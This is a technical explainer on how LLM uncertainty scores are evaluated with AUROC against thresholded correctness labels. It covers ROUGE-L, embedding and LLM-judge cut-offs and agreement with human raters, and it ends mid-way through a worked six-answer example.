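# Evaluating LLM uncertainty with AUROC when correctness is decided by a threshold

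## What the evaluation measures and how it proceeds

Uncertainty quantification for large language models tries to give each answer a number that indicates how unreliable the answer is likely to be. This is useful because a model's false answers usually read as fluently as its true ones. With a good uncertainty score, a system could decline doubtful questions or pass them on to a search engine or a person. Researchers have proposed many such scores, and most compare them by much the same procedure, which ends with computing the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC).

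Nobody can look up a model's true uncertainty. Question-answering benchmarks include reference answers but not reference uncertainties, so evaluators check the uncertainty score against something they can observe, nearly always whether the answer was correct. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, surveyed 159 papers and found that 146 evaluate against correctness. Of those 146, 81 report only ranking metrics, a family that includes AUROC. A few papers use other targets, such as whether a supplied document supports the answer or whether the question has a valid answer.

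Correctness is an imperfect stand-in for what an uncertainty score measures. If a model has learned a common misconception in training and repeats it every time it is asked, its answers hardly vary, so a score that measures variation will be low. The score is accurate as a measure of variation, but the evaluation counts it against the score because the answer is wrong. This problem affects *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). Its method is designed to detect "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, but its benchmarks contain wrong answers of every kind, including errors the model makes consistently. The paper therefore describes its results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

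### One question through the five stages

*Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) breaks the common procedure into five stages. An example is the question "What is the capital of France?", with the reference answer "Paris".

1. Generation. The model writes an answer, say "The capital of France is Paris".
2. Correctness calculation. A correctness function compares the answer with the reference and returns a graded score. A common choice is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Here that sequence is the single word "Paris", which is one of the six words in the answer and the whole of the reference. The usual F1 form of ROUGE-L combines the two proportions, 1/6 and 1, into a score of about 0.29.
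3. Correctness discretization. The evaluator picks a correctness cut-off, τ, and labels the answer correct if its score reaches τ. With τ at 0.3 this answer is incorrect. With τ at 0.1 it is correct.
4. Uncertainty quantification. The method under test computes its uncertainty score for the same question.
5. Evaluation. After doing all this for every question in the benchmark, the evaluator has a list of pairs, each a right-or-wrong label with an uncertainty score, and computes a metric from the list. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

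The answer in the example is true but counts as wrong at a cut-off of 0.3, because five of its six words are not in the one-word reference. Experimenters reduce this problem by prompting for short answers. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, for instance, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) instruct the model to answer "as briefly as possible" and show it five examples.

The answer that the evaluator judges is often not one of the answers used to compute uncertainty, which matters for interpreting the result. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) took the judged answer from a beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations and favours the likely ones. They computed uncertainty from a separate set of answers, ten per question in most of their experiments. Farquhar and colleagues instead varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is.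 They judged one answer generated at temperature 0.1 and computed uncertainty from ten generated at temperature 1. Raveendran and colleagues kept that division in November 2026.

When the uncertainty score is based on the variety among one set of outputs and correctness is judged on another output, the score applies to the question as a whole, while the label applies to a single answer. AUROC then measures whether that variety predicts the correctness of the judged answer. This is harmless when only one answer per question is judged, but it matters when there are several. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) judged ten answers to each question in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*. A score that is identical for all ten can reach a high AUROC over the pooled answers by identifying the hard questions, but its AUROC is exactly 0.5 when only answers to the same question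 are compared.

### The uncertainty scores

The simplest score is the sequence negative log-likelihood (NLL). The model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, the product of these is the probability of the whole answer, and NLL is minus the logarithm of that product. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "London" 0.1, their NLLs are 0.69 and 2.30. The drawback is that NLL grows as an answer gets longer, because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by another number below one. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.9 has an NLL of 0.11, while a six-token answer with a probability of 0.9 for each token has an NLL of 0.63.

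The length-normalised likelihood removes this effect by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, which puts both of those answers at 0.11. Its exponential form is the perplexity. Kuhn and colleagues point out that dividing by length assumes that uncertainty does not depend on length. This is sometimes false, since a long answer to a question with a short reference may well indicate uncertainty. In their experiments, normalising mattered a good deal on CoQA, which has conversational questions about a supplied paragraph, and not at all on TriviaQA, which has trivia questions whose answers are mostly a word or two.

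Both likelihood scores treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as rival answers. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, treats them as one. The method samples several answers and groups together those that imply each other in the context of the question, with a smaller language model deciding which ones do. It then adds up the probabilities within each group and takes the entropy over groups:

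SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x),

where x is the question and c runs over the groups of meaning. In their own illustration, "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Merging the first two gives groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33, which better reflects a model that is fairly sure of its answer. On TriviaQA, with ten samples per question, the largest model they tested gave on average 3.89 distinct meanings for questions it got wrong and 1.89 for questions it got right. Farquhar and colleagues added a discrete version that replaces the model's probabilities with the share of samples in each group. It works with models that return only text.

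Huang and colleagues describe another family of three scores, taken from earlier work by Lin and colleagues, that use a similarity graph. A second model rates the similarity of every pair of sampled answers between 0 and 1, and the ratings become the weights of a graph whose nodes are the answers. EigV approximates the number of separate clusters from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the graph. Deg is one minus the average similarity. Ecc, short for eccentricity, measures spread using vectors derived from the same matrix. For the three samples "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", with ratings of 1 for the same meaning and 0 otherwise, EigV is 2 and Deg is 0.44. These scores don't require sorting answers into groups, so answers that partly agree can count as partly similar.

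Finally, the experimenter can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Huang and colleagues caution that this number depends heavily on the format of the prompt. A related method, P(True), shows the model its own answer alongside other sampled answers, asks whether its own answer is true, and uses the probability of the reply "True" as the score. Both methods give higher scores when the model is more confident, so the evaluator reverses them before comparing them with the other scores.

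These uncertainty scores have very different scales. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, semantic entropy could exceed 100, while Deg and Ecc stayed between 0 and 1. AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the answers, so it can be used to compare all of the scores without rescaling them.

### Two thresholds

Two different thresholds appear in this procedure, and papers often call both of them just "the threshold".

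The evaluator uses a cut-off on the correctness score to decide which answers count as right, and fixes it before computing any metric. This correctness cut-off requires a reference answer, so it can be used only in the experiment. The decision threshold is the uncertainty score above which a system would flag an answer as doubtful or refuse to give it. A deployed system needs this threshold because it has no reference answer.

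The earlier answer, "The capital of France is Paris", has a ROUGE-L score of 0.29. Suppose its semantic entropy is 0.33. If the correctness cut-off is 0.3 and the decision threshold is 0.5, the evaluator labels the answer wrong but the system accepts it, which counts as a miss. If the decision threshold drops to 0.2, the label stays the same but the system flags the answer, which counts as a successful detection. If the decision threshold instead stays at 0.5 and the correctness cut-off drops to 0.1, the system still accepts the answer, but the evaluator now scores that as the right decision, even though the model and the uncertainty method haven't changed.

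Sharma and colleagues use separate symbols for the two thresholds, λ for the similarity threshold that produces the labels and τ for the decision threshold. Huang and colleagues use τ for the correctness cut-off, so τ refers to different thresholds in the two papers.

AUROC is calculated over all values of the decision threshold. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this in the usual way, by sweeping the threshold across the entropy scores. At each value, the evaluator calculates the share of incorrect answers the system would flag and the share of correct answers it would flag by mistake. Plotting the first against the second gives the ROC curve, and AUROC is the area under it. A metric such as accuracy at a chosen decision threshold corresponds to a single point on that curve.

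*Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) calls AUROC "threshold-independent", in contrast to balanced accuracy, for which it fixes an uncertainty level. This is true of the decision threshold on uncertainty, which AUROC sweeps over. But when the correctness labels come from a graded score, they still depend on a single cut-off, and AUROC doesn't average over other values of it.

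### Where the recipe came from

The combination of a ROUGE-L cut-off with AUROC goes back to Kuhn and colleagues. They tested OPT, a family of openly available models, at sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, on about 8,000 questions each from CoQA and TriviaQA. An answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference was above 0.3. Following earlier work on uncertainty, they framed the task as predicting whether to rely on a given answer, which is a yes-or-no classification problem and so has an ROC curve. With the largest model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. They also tried other correctness criteria and judged their results robust to the choice. (Their text defines AUROC as the chance that the correct answer has the higher uncertainty score, which is the wrong way round. Farquhar and colleagues state it correctly, in terms of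 confidence.)

They preferred AUROC to the Brier score, a standard classification measure that averages the squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome, 1 or 0. A language model gives a probability for a particular string of tokens, but they argued that computing a Brier score requires the total probability of every possible phrasing of the correct answer, which is intractable for free text. Entropy avoids this problem because it is an average over the model's outputs and can be estimated from a modest number of random samples.

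The argument is sound for exact probabilities, but it seems weaker for estimates. A year later, the same three researchers and Jannik Kossen published discrete semantic entropy, which approximates the probability of a meaning by its share of the samples. A rough Brier score could use the same shares. Confidence stated in words and P(True) are already on a probability scale. The better case for AUROC is probably practical. NLL and entropy are not probabilities of being correct, so an evaluator who wants to include them in the same comparison needs a metric that uses only the order of the scores.

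Recent papers still use this procedure, but they decide correctness differently. Chattopadhyay, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Concentration Uncertainty*, cite Kuhn and colleagues for their evaluation, compare the model's first answer with the reference, and compute AUROC from ten generations per question. They count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap, exceeds 0.1. Sharma and colleagues require a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.7 or a score above 0.5 on BLEURT, a similarity measure computed by a trained model. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) keeps the structure but replaces word overlap with an entailment model's probability that the reference and the answer mean the same thing, and this probability also needs a threshold.

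Researchers also use AUROC to design their methods, not only to report results. Raveendran and colleagues' clustering procedure has two settings, and for each pairing of model and dataset they search for the values that give the highest AUROC in cross-validation. The correctness labels therefore affect both which version of the uncertainty score they test and the AUROC it receives.

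## Scoring an answer and choosing the correctness cut-off

Whether a free-text answer is labelled right or wrong depends on the correctness function, which returns a score s, usually between 0 and 1, and on the cut-off τ. A value of τ means little without its correctness function, since 0.5 can be strict on one scale and lenient on another.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) sorts the functions that uncertainty papers use to score answers into three families: word overlap, embedding similarity, and judgement by a second language model. The last family includes both small models trained to compare texts and large general-purpose models given the task in a prompt. The two kinds behave differently at the cut-off, so it helps to treat them separately.

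### Word overlap

ROUGE-L starts from the longest sequence of words that the two texts share, called the longest common subsequence, which may have gaps. If that sequence has L words, the answer has n and the reference has m, then

precision = L / n,  recall = L / m,  F1 = 2L / (n + m).

F1, the usual choice, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If the reference is the single word "Paris" and the answer contains it, L and m are both 1, and F1 is 2/(n + 1). The next four answers are all correct, but "Paris" scores 1, "Paris, France" scores 0.667, "It is Paris" scores 0.5, and "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.286.

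A wrong answer can score much higher than the correct sentence about Paris, which scored 0.286. If the reference is "the Atlantic Ocean" and the model answers "The Pacific Ocean", the longest common subsequence is "the ocean", two of the three words on each side, so F1 is 0.667 and the answer passes at a cut-off of 0.5. No cut-off labels both examples correctly, because τ must be at most 0.286 to accept the Paris answer and above 0.667 to reject the Pacific one.

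ROUGE-L recall does better on this pair because it ignores the length of the answer. The Paris sentence gets 1 and the Pacific answer still gets 0.667, so only the Paris sentence counts as correct at a cut-off of 1.0, which Santilli and colleagues use for recall. An answer reaches that cut-off only if it contains every word of the reference, in order. Extra words never lower the score, even when they change the answer's meaning. "Paris or London" has a recall of 1 against "Paris", and "The bridge is not open" has a recall of 1 against "The bridge is open". Santilli and colleagues warn that a model could exploit this by listing several wrong answers next to the right one.

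Token F1 comes from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The formula is the same, except that L becomes the number of shared words in any order, and a question with several reference answers gets the best of the scores. "Germany beat Brazil" therefore scores 1 against "Brazil beat Germany", where ROUGE-L F1 gives 0.333. The standard SQuAD script also deletes articles and punctuation before it counts. That sounds trivial, but it shortens "The capital of France is Paris" to five words and raises its score to 0.333. At a cut-off of 0.3 the same answer is then correct by token F1 and incorrect by ROUGE-L. (ROUGE-1, which a few papers use, also counts shared words without regard to order but keeps the articles.)

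All of these functions miss paraphrases. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023), which introduced the similarity-graph scores, gives several examples from its own data. In one, the question is "Were they nice to the other critters?", the reference is "no", and a model replied "They were mean to the other animals". The reply is correct but shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0 and any positive cut-off rejects it. The answer "GCC" also scores 0 when the reference spells out "Gulf Cooperation Council".

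Santilli and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the fact that researchers first used these functions in question answering to evaluate systems trained on the benchmark itself. Those systems had learned to answer in the form of the reference answers. A chat model that has seen no examples from the benchmark may answer in a different form. Examples in the prompt help, but Santilli and colleagues think they don't fully solve the problem.

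### Embeddings and trained comparison models

Embedding functions compare vectors instead of words. SentenceBERT, for instance, turns the whole answer into one vector and the whole reference into another, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. BERTScore gives each token a vector that depends on its context, finds the most similar reference token for each answer token, and combines these similarities into a precision. Matching each reference token to its most similar answer token gives a recall, and the two combine into an F1 as before.

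These scores can be high for a paraphrase, but they have no natural cut-off for correctness. A cosine of 0.5 does not mean that the answer is half right, or that it has an even chance of being right, and two encoders can give quite different cosines for the same pair of texts. Santilli and colleagues try SentenceBERT with cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.9. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses 0.5 with a different encoder from the same software library. These scores may also be high for a wrong answer on the right topic. For example, "Pacific Ocean" and "Atlantic Ocean" are close in meaning by most standards, but only one of them answers the question.

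Multiple-choice questions can be scored without a cut-off. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested models on ScienceQA, a set of illustrated science questions with answer options, and prompted for an explanation as well as a choice. Because ROUGE-L was unsuitable for comparing long explanations with a short option, they used an encoder to embed the model's answer and each option. They took the option with the highest cosine similarity to the answer as the model's choice, and labelled the answer correct if that option was right. The label depends only on which similarity is largest, so τ isn't needed. This method requires a list of wrong answers, which most free-form benchmarks don't have.

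AlignScore is a model trained specifically to compare texts. It is based on RoBERTa, a small language model by current standards, and its training data combine tasks such as fact verification, paraphrase detection, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one text implies another). It returns a continuous score for how well the content of the answer agrees with the reference, and Santilli and colleagues set the correctness cut-off at 0.5. BLEURT, the trained measure that Sharma and colleagues use alongside ROUGE-L, also needs a cut-off.

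### LLM judges

An LLM judge is usually given the question, the reference and the answer, and labels the answer correct or incorrect. Because this label is already binary, the evaluator sets no τ. Santilli and colleagues use Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, with a prompt from Farquhar and colleagues. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, use Llama 3.1 70B. They also apply token F1 to short-phrase answers, but use only the judge for full sentences, since they consider F1 applicable only when the answer has roughly the same form as the reference.

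A judge model that labels answers correct or incorrect still applies a standard of correctness. That standard depends on the prompt's wording and the model's tendencies rather than on a numeric cut-off, so a different judge may label the same answers differently.

Some judges return a grade, so the evaluator must again choose a cut-off. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate the consistency of each answer with the reference from 0 to 100, rescaled the rating to between 0 and 1, and counted an answer as correct if it scored above 0.7. The prompt for each dataset contained two worked examples, one rated 100 and one rated 0. In the TriviaQA prompt, the answer "London" was rated 0 because the reference was "York". The judge returned a usable number for 99.34% of the answers, and they dropped the rest.

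The examples show only the two ends of the scale, so the judge has no guidance on what a 60 or an 80 should mean. The cut-off of 0.7 matters only for answers in this middle range, which are incomplete, hedged or slightly off. If an answer gives the right year but the wrong month, for example, whether it counts as correct depends on the score GPT-3.5 assigns and the τ the evaluator chose.

The judge also made a kind of mistake that word overlap doesn't make. For a question about when it became law to stand for the American national anthem, the reference was a date in 1942. GPT-3.5 answered that no federal law requires people to stand, and then rated its own answer 100. Lin and colleagues believe that it relied on its own knowledge and largely ignored the reference. Such a rating is a mistake if the label is meant to measure agreement with the benchmark, but it may be closer to the truth if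 the reference is wrong or out of date.

### From a score to a label

With the score s and the cut-off τ in place, the label z is

z = 1 (correct) if s ≥ τ, and z = 0 (incorrect) otherwise.

Many papers write s > τ instead of s ≥ τ. The difference is negligible for a score that varies smoothly, but word-overlap scores on short texts take only a few values, so ties with the cut-off are common. "It is Paris" scores exactly 0.5 against "Paris", so with τ = 0.5 it is correct under s ≥ τ and incorrect under s > τ. After the script removes articles, "Pacific Ocean" shares one word of two with "Atlantic Ocean", so its token F1 is also exactly 0.5. The strict rule therefore rejects the right answer about Paris as well as the wrong ocean. A cut-off of 1.0 requires s ≥ τ, because no score can exceed 1 and s > τ would label every answer incorrect.

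For ROUGE-L F1 it is possible to work out what a cut-off requires. Take an answer that contains the whole reference in order, so that L equals m. Its score is 2m/(n + m), and it passes when

n ≤ m (2/τ − 1).

So among answers that contain the reference, the cut-off is a limit on length, and the limit is proportional to the length of the reference. The longest answers that pass are these:

| τ | One-word reference | Three-word reference |
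|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 words | 57 words |
| 0.3 | 5 words | 17 words |
| 0.5 | 3 words | 9 words |
| 0.7 | 1 word | 5 words |
| 0.9 | 1 word | 3 words |

At τ = 0.1, the length limit hardly matters for a one-sentence answer, and with a one-word reference the rule in effect checks whether the answer contains that word. At τ = 0.7, only a one-word answer can be marked correct against a one-word reference. On a benchmark with short references, much of the effect of raising τ from 0.3 to 0.7 is therefore to require shorter answers, though a researcher may think of it as requiring more accurate ones.

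A low cut-off can accept wrong answers when references are longer. For example, "The United Nations" scores 0.286 against "the Gulf Cooperation Council" because both contain "the", so it passes at a cut-off of 0.1.

### Cut-offs in use

The table gives cut-offs as the papers themselves state them.

| Paper | Correctness function | Labelled correct if |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues (2023) | ROUGE-L | above 0.3 |
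| Lin and colleagues (2023) | GPT-3.5 rating, rescaled to 0–1 | above 0.7 |
| Duan and colleagues (2023) | ROUGE-L | above 0.5 |
| | sentence-embedding similarity | above 0.5 |
| Aichberger and colleagues (2024) | token F1, short phrases only | above 0.5 |
| Santilli and colleagues (2025) | ROUGE-L F1 | cut-offs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 |
| | ROUGE-L recall | 1.0 |
| | ROUGE-1 F1 | cut-off of 0.1 |
| | token F1 | cut-off of 0.3 |
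| | BERTScore F1 | cut-off of 0.8 |
| | SentenceBERT similarity | cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.9 |
| | AlignScore | cut-off of 0.5 |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) | ROUGE-L F1 | above 0.1 |
| Sharma and colleagues (2026) | ROUGE-L, or BLEURT | at least 0.7, or above 0.5 |

These cut-offs are worth checking in the original papers. Santilli and colleagues list Kuhn and colleagues' cut-off as 0.5 in a table of earlier work, but Kuhn and colleagues themselves report 0.3. Duan and colleagues also give 0.3, the value they used when they repeated some of Kuhn and colleagues' experiments for comparison.

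Four of these papers each base their main results on a single ROUGE-L cut-off. The cut-offs range from 0.1 to 0.7, and the papers with the lowest and highest values both date from 2026, so the field does not seem to be settling on a value. Chattopadhyay et al. would count "The capital of France is Paris" as correct. The same answer would fail the ROUGE-L tests of Kuhn et al., Duan et al. and Sharma et al., though Sharma et al. would still accept it if its BLEURT score were above 0.5.

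Some of the spread is reasonable, because the papers ask for different kinds of answer. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prompted their models for a complete textual answer. Their cut-off of 0.1 suits that prompt, because 0.5 would reject most correct full-sentence answers to questions with one-word references. But 0.1 would be a poor choice for a study that asks for short phrases. Correct short phrases score high anyway, so the low cut-off would mainly let in wrong answers that share a word or two with the reference. Two papers with the same model, dataset and correctness function can still define a correct answer differently, and a cut-off copied from an earlier paper suits a new study only if the two prompts ask for similar kinds of answer.

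### How well the labels agree with people

One can test a cut-off by comparing its labels with human labels. Santilli and colleagues did this for 450 answers, 150 each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open (questions that people typed into Google) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). The answers came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was instructed to reply in "a single brief but complete sentence". Four people rated each answer as equivalent or not equivalent to the reference. They were instructed to ignore their own knowledge, and to accept different wording and additional detail as long as the detail introduced no contradiction.

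The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of answers on which the two sets of labels agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The prompted judge and AlignScore agreed best with the raters, followed by ROUGE-L recall at a cut-off of 1.0. Most of the other word-overlap and embedding functions agreed poorly, and some showed no agreement at the cut-offs tested. Santilli and colleagues attribute much of this to the choice of cut-off. Agreement with the raters changed a great deal for ROUGE-L F1, BERTScore and SentenceBERT as the cut-off moved, but much less for ROUGE-L recall and AlignScore.

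A plausible reason for the difference lies in how each function spreads out its scores. Santilli and colleagues plotted the scores against the length of the answer, using answers on which all four raters agreed. AlignScore separated the correct from the incorrect at every length. When two groups are well apart, a cut-off anywhere in the gap produces nearly the same labels. ROUGE-L F1 fell as answers grew longer, so that correct long answers overlapped with incorrect short ones, and every shift of the cut-off moved some answers of each kind across the line. It marks answers down for additional words, which the guidelines told the raters to allow. (Some uncertainty scores also rise with length, which means these labelling errors can favour one uncertainty method over another.)

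The best cut-off also differed between datasets and depended heavily on how wordy the answers were. The formula for the length limit explains why this should happen with ROUGE-L F1, because it depends on the ratio of answer length to reference length, which changes with the dataset, the model and the prompt. The ratio can also change within a dataset. CoQA mixes short and longer references, as Kuhn and colleagues note, so a single τ sets a tight limit for some of its questions and a loose one for others.

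A badly placed cut-off can give nearly every answer the same label. Suppose the raters accept 60 answers out of 100, and all the answers are full sentences while the references are single words. At a cut-off of 0.5, the function might accept only 5 answers. Even if the raters accept all 5, the two sets of labels agree on 45 answers, compared with 41 expected by chance, so kappa is about 0.07. AUROC can be computed, but the estimate is imprecise because only 5 answers are labelled correct. If the function accepts none, kappa is exactly 0 and AUROC cannot be computed.

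Kappa is more demanding than the percentage of agreement that some papers report. Lin and colleagues checked their GPT-3.5 judge by hand on 33 answers for each combination of dataset and model, about 100 per dataset. The judge agreed with them on 98.0% of the answers for TriviaQA, 95.9% for Natural Questions and 90.9% for CoQA. On CoQA the judge had accepted about 65% of the answers from these three models, so a judge that accepted everything would agree with it roughly 65% of the time. If the hand-checked sample was similar, 90.9% agreement corresponds to a kappa of around 0.8. That is good, and much better than ROUGE-L F1 at a bad cut-off, but it leaves about one label in eleven wrong. They checked the judge's labels only at a cut-off of 0.7, so their figures don't show whether 0.6 or 0.8 would have done better.

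Santilli and colleagues used answers from only one model and one prompt, and ROUGE-L F1 would probably have done better with a prompt for short phrases. The raters judged equivalence to the reference, so a true answer counts as incorrect if it differs from a faulty reference. Santilli and colleagues also chose the 0.8 cut-off for BERTScore because it gave the highest agreement with these same raters, so BERTScore's result is somewhat inflated. These limits seem unlikely to reverse the main finding, because the functions that did well did so over a wide range of cut-offs.

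They recommend using an LLM judge where possible, and checking it against human labels before using it on a new task. The same check is a sensible way to set τ for a graded function. For each dataset and prompt, an evaluator can label a sample of answers by hand, then see which τ agrees best with those labels and how quickly agreement falls on either side. If the peak is sharp, the correctness labels will depend on the exact value of τ. The judge is also the most expensive of these functions to run, which is one reason ROUGE-L is still used.

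### Answers that make many claims

The answers discussed so far each contain one fact to check. A biography or summary contains dozens, and usually some are right and others wrong. Evaluators commonly score such an answer by the share of its claims that are correct.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, follow this procedure with biographies and with short texts on subjects such as mountains and chemical elements. A language model splits each response into around 25 claims. A grading model compares each claim with the Wikipedia article on the subject and marks it as supported or not. They discard subjective claims, which nobody can verify, and average the remaining marks to grade the response. They compute AUROC for individual claims, where the label is already binary. For whole responses, they report the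 correlation between confidence and grade, without setting a cut-off on the grade.

To compute an AUROC for whole responses, an evaluator has to choose a cut-off τ for the share of true claims, which sets how much error a correct response may contain. At τ = 0.8, a response with 25 claims may contain five false ones and still count as correct. A response with five claims may contain one, and a response with four may contain none, since three out of four is only 0.75. At τ = 1.0, a single false claim makes the whole response incorrect.

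A cut-off that nearly all responses pass, or nearly all fail, is not very useful. In the biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 72% of the claims were correct. If every response had 25 claims, each correct with that probability independently of the others, about 99% of the responses would pass at a cut-off of 0.5, about a quarter at 0.8, and fewer than one in a thousand at 1.0. Actual scores would be more spread out because real errors cluster, since a model tends to know some people well and others hardly at all. Still, a cut-off that sounds moderate or strict can easily put nearly all the responses on one side.

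The share of correct units also depends on their size. Bouchard and colleagues graded the same biographies both by claim and by sentence. For GPT-4o-mini, 65% of the claims were correct but only 35% of the sentences. This seems to be mainly because a sentence contains several claims, and one false claim makes the whole sentence incorrect. The sentence figures also include subjective material. At a cut-off of 0.5, a typical response would pass if graded by claim but fail if graded by sentence.

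The share of correct claims also doesn't reflect how much a response says or how serious its errors are. A response with two safe claims, both correct, scores 1, while one with 30 claims, 27 of them correct, scores 0.9 even though it may be far more informative. A wrong date for a minor award lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death. An evaluator could instead label a response incorrect whenever it contains any of a chosen set of errors. This would better match how people use such texts, but the evaluator would have to decide in advance which errors matter.

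## Computing AUROC from the labels

Once every answer has a label, the AUROC calculation no longer uses the graded correctness score. At a cut-off of 0.3, for example, answers that scored 0.31 and 0.95 count as equally correct. The calculation uses only the labels, which divide the answers into n_C correct and n_W incorrect ones, and an uncertainty score u for each answer.

### The curve and the pairs

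The ROC curve plots two shares against each other as the decision threshold t moves:

hit rate(t) = share of the incorrect answers with u > t,

false alarm rate(t) = share of the correct answers with u > t.

*Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (Gneiting and Vogel, 2018) uses the terms hit rate and false alarm rate. Other fields call the hit rate sensitivity, recall or the true positive rate, and the false alarm rate the false positive rate. The curve plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with straight lines joining the points. As t falls, it runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

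The area under the curve can also be found by counting pairs. Match every correct answer i with every incorrect answer j. A pair counts 1 if the correct answer has the lower uncertainty, ½ if the two are tied, and 0 otherwise. AUROC is the average:

AUROC = (1 / n_C n_W) Σ_i Σ_j [ 1(u_i < u_j) + ½ · 1(u_i = u_j) ].

We can see why the two agree by dividing the unit square into n_C columns and n_W rows, with one cell per pair. Lowering t past an incorrect answer's score moves the curve up one row, and lowering it past a correct answer's score moves the curve right one column. A cell lies under the curve exactly when the system flags its incorrect answer before its correct one. If the two answers have the same score, the curve crosses the cell diagonally and half of the cell lies under it.

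Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, showed that this probability is also what the Wilcoxon rank test estimates. That gives a shortcut, which is useful because 500 answers of each kind already make 250,000 pairs. Rank all the answers from least to most uncertain, giving tied answers their average rank, and add up the ranks of the incorrect ones to get R. Then

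AUROC = [R − n_W(n_W + 1)/2] / (n_C n_W).

Ties matter more than one might expect. Discrete semantic entropy from ten samples can take at most 42 values, one for each way of splitting ten into group sizes, and it is zero whenever all ten samples agree. Take 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, and suppose the entropy is zero for 60 of the correct ones and 20 of the incorrect ones. Those answers form 1,200 tied pairs out of 10,000, which contribute 0.06 to AUROC if each counts half and nothing if ties count zero. The formula in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* has a strict inequality and no term for ties. Anyone who coded it literally would put a score with many ties at a disadvantage against one that varies smoothly. (Software that builds the curve and measures the area with trapezoids gets this right automatically, so the paper's own results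 may well be unaffected.)

### Which way round

The positive class is the one that a high score should indicate. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* treats incorrect answers as the positive class and ranks by uncertainty. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) treats correct answers as the positive class and ranks by confidence. The two conventions give the same AUROC because swapping the classes and reversing the score cancel out. Doing only one of these turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2.

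Kuhn and colleagues' reversed definition makes only one of these changes. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, describes the positive class as the answers the model is certain about. That confuses the label with the score, because the evaluation is testing certainty and the classes therefore have to come from correctness.

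An AUROC well below 0.5 is a reason to check the score's sign, though it can be genuine. One score in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* is the semantic entropy of a model's answers to five paraphrases of the question. For Gemma 3 27B, this score had an AUROC of 0.761 on TriviaQA but 0.334 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A sign error would probably have affected both. The paper suggests that reasoning failures come from confident but incorrect reasoning. The labels might also contribute, because the paper uses a ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.3 for the maths problems too. A worked solution can share most of its words with the reference and still end with the wrong number.

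### Six answers at two cut-offs

This example uses six answers, A to F, and two uncertainty measures, U and V. The table gives each answer's correctness score and its uncertainty rank under each measure, where 1 is the most confident.

| Answer | Correctness | Rank by U | Rank by V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 0.6 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 0.4 | 2 | 6 |
| E | 0.2 | 5 | 3 |
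| F | 0.1 | 6 | 4 |

With τ at 0.3, A, B, C and D are correct, and E and F are incorrect. That makes 4 × 2 = 8 pairs. Each cell below gives the rank of the correct answer, the rank of the incorrect one, and how much the pair counts.

| Pair (correct, incorrect) | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| A, E | 3 and 5: 1 | 1 and 3: 1 |
| A, F | 3 and 6: 1 | 1 and 4: 1 |
| B, E | 4 and 5: 1 | 2 and 3: 1 |
| B, F | 4 and 6: 1 | 2 and 4: 1 |
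| C, E | 1 and 5: 1 | 5 and 3: 0 |
| C, F | 1 and 6: 1 | 5 and 4: 0 |
| D, E | 2 and 5: 1 | 6 and 3: 0 |
| D, F | 2 and 6: 1 | 6 and 4: 0 |
| AUROC | 8/8 = 1.0 | 4/8 = 0.5 |

With τ at 0.7, only A and B are correct. There are 2 × 4 = 8 pairs again, but four of them are new.

| Pair (correct, incorrect) | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| A, C | 3 and 1: 0 | 1 and 5: 1 |
| A, D | 3 and 2: 0 | 1 and 6: 1 |
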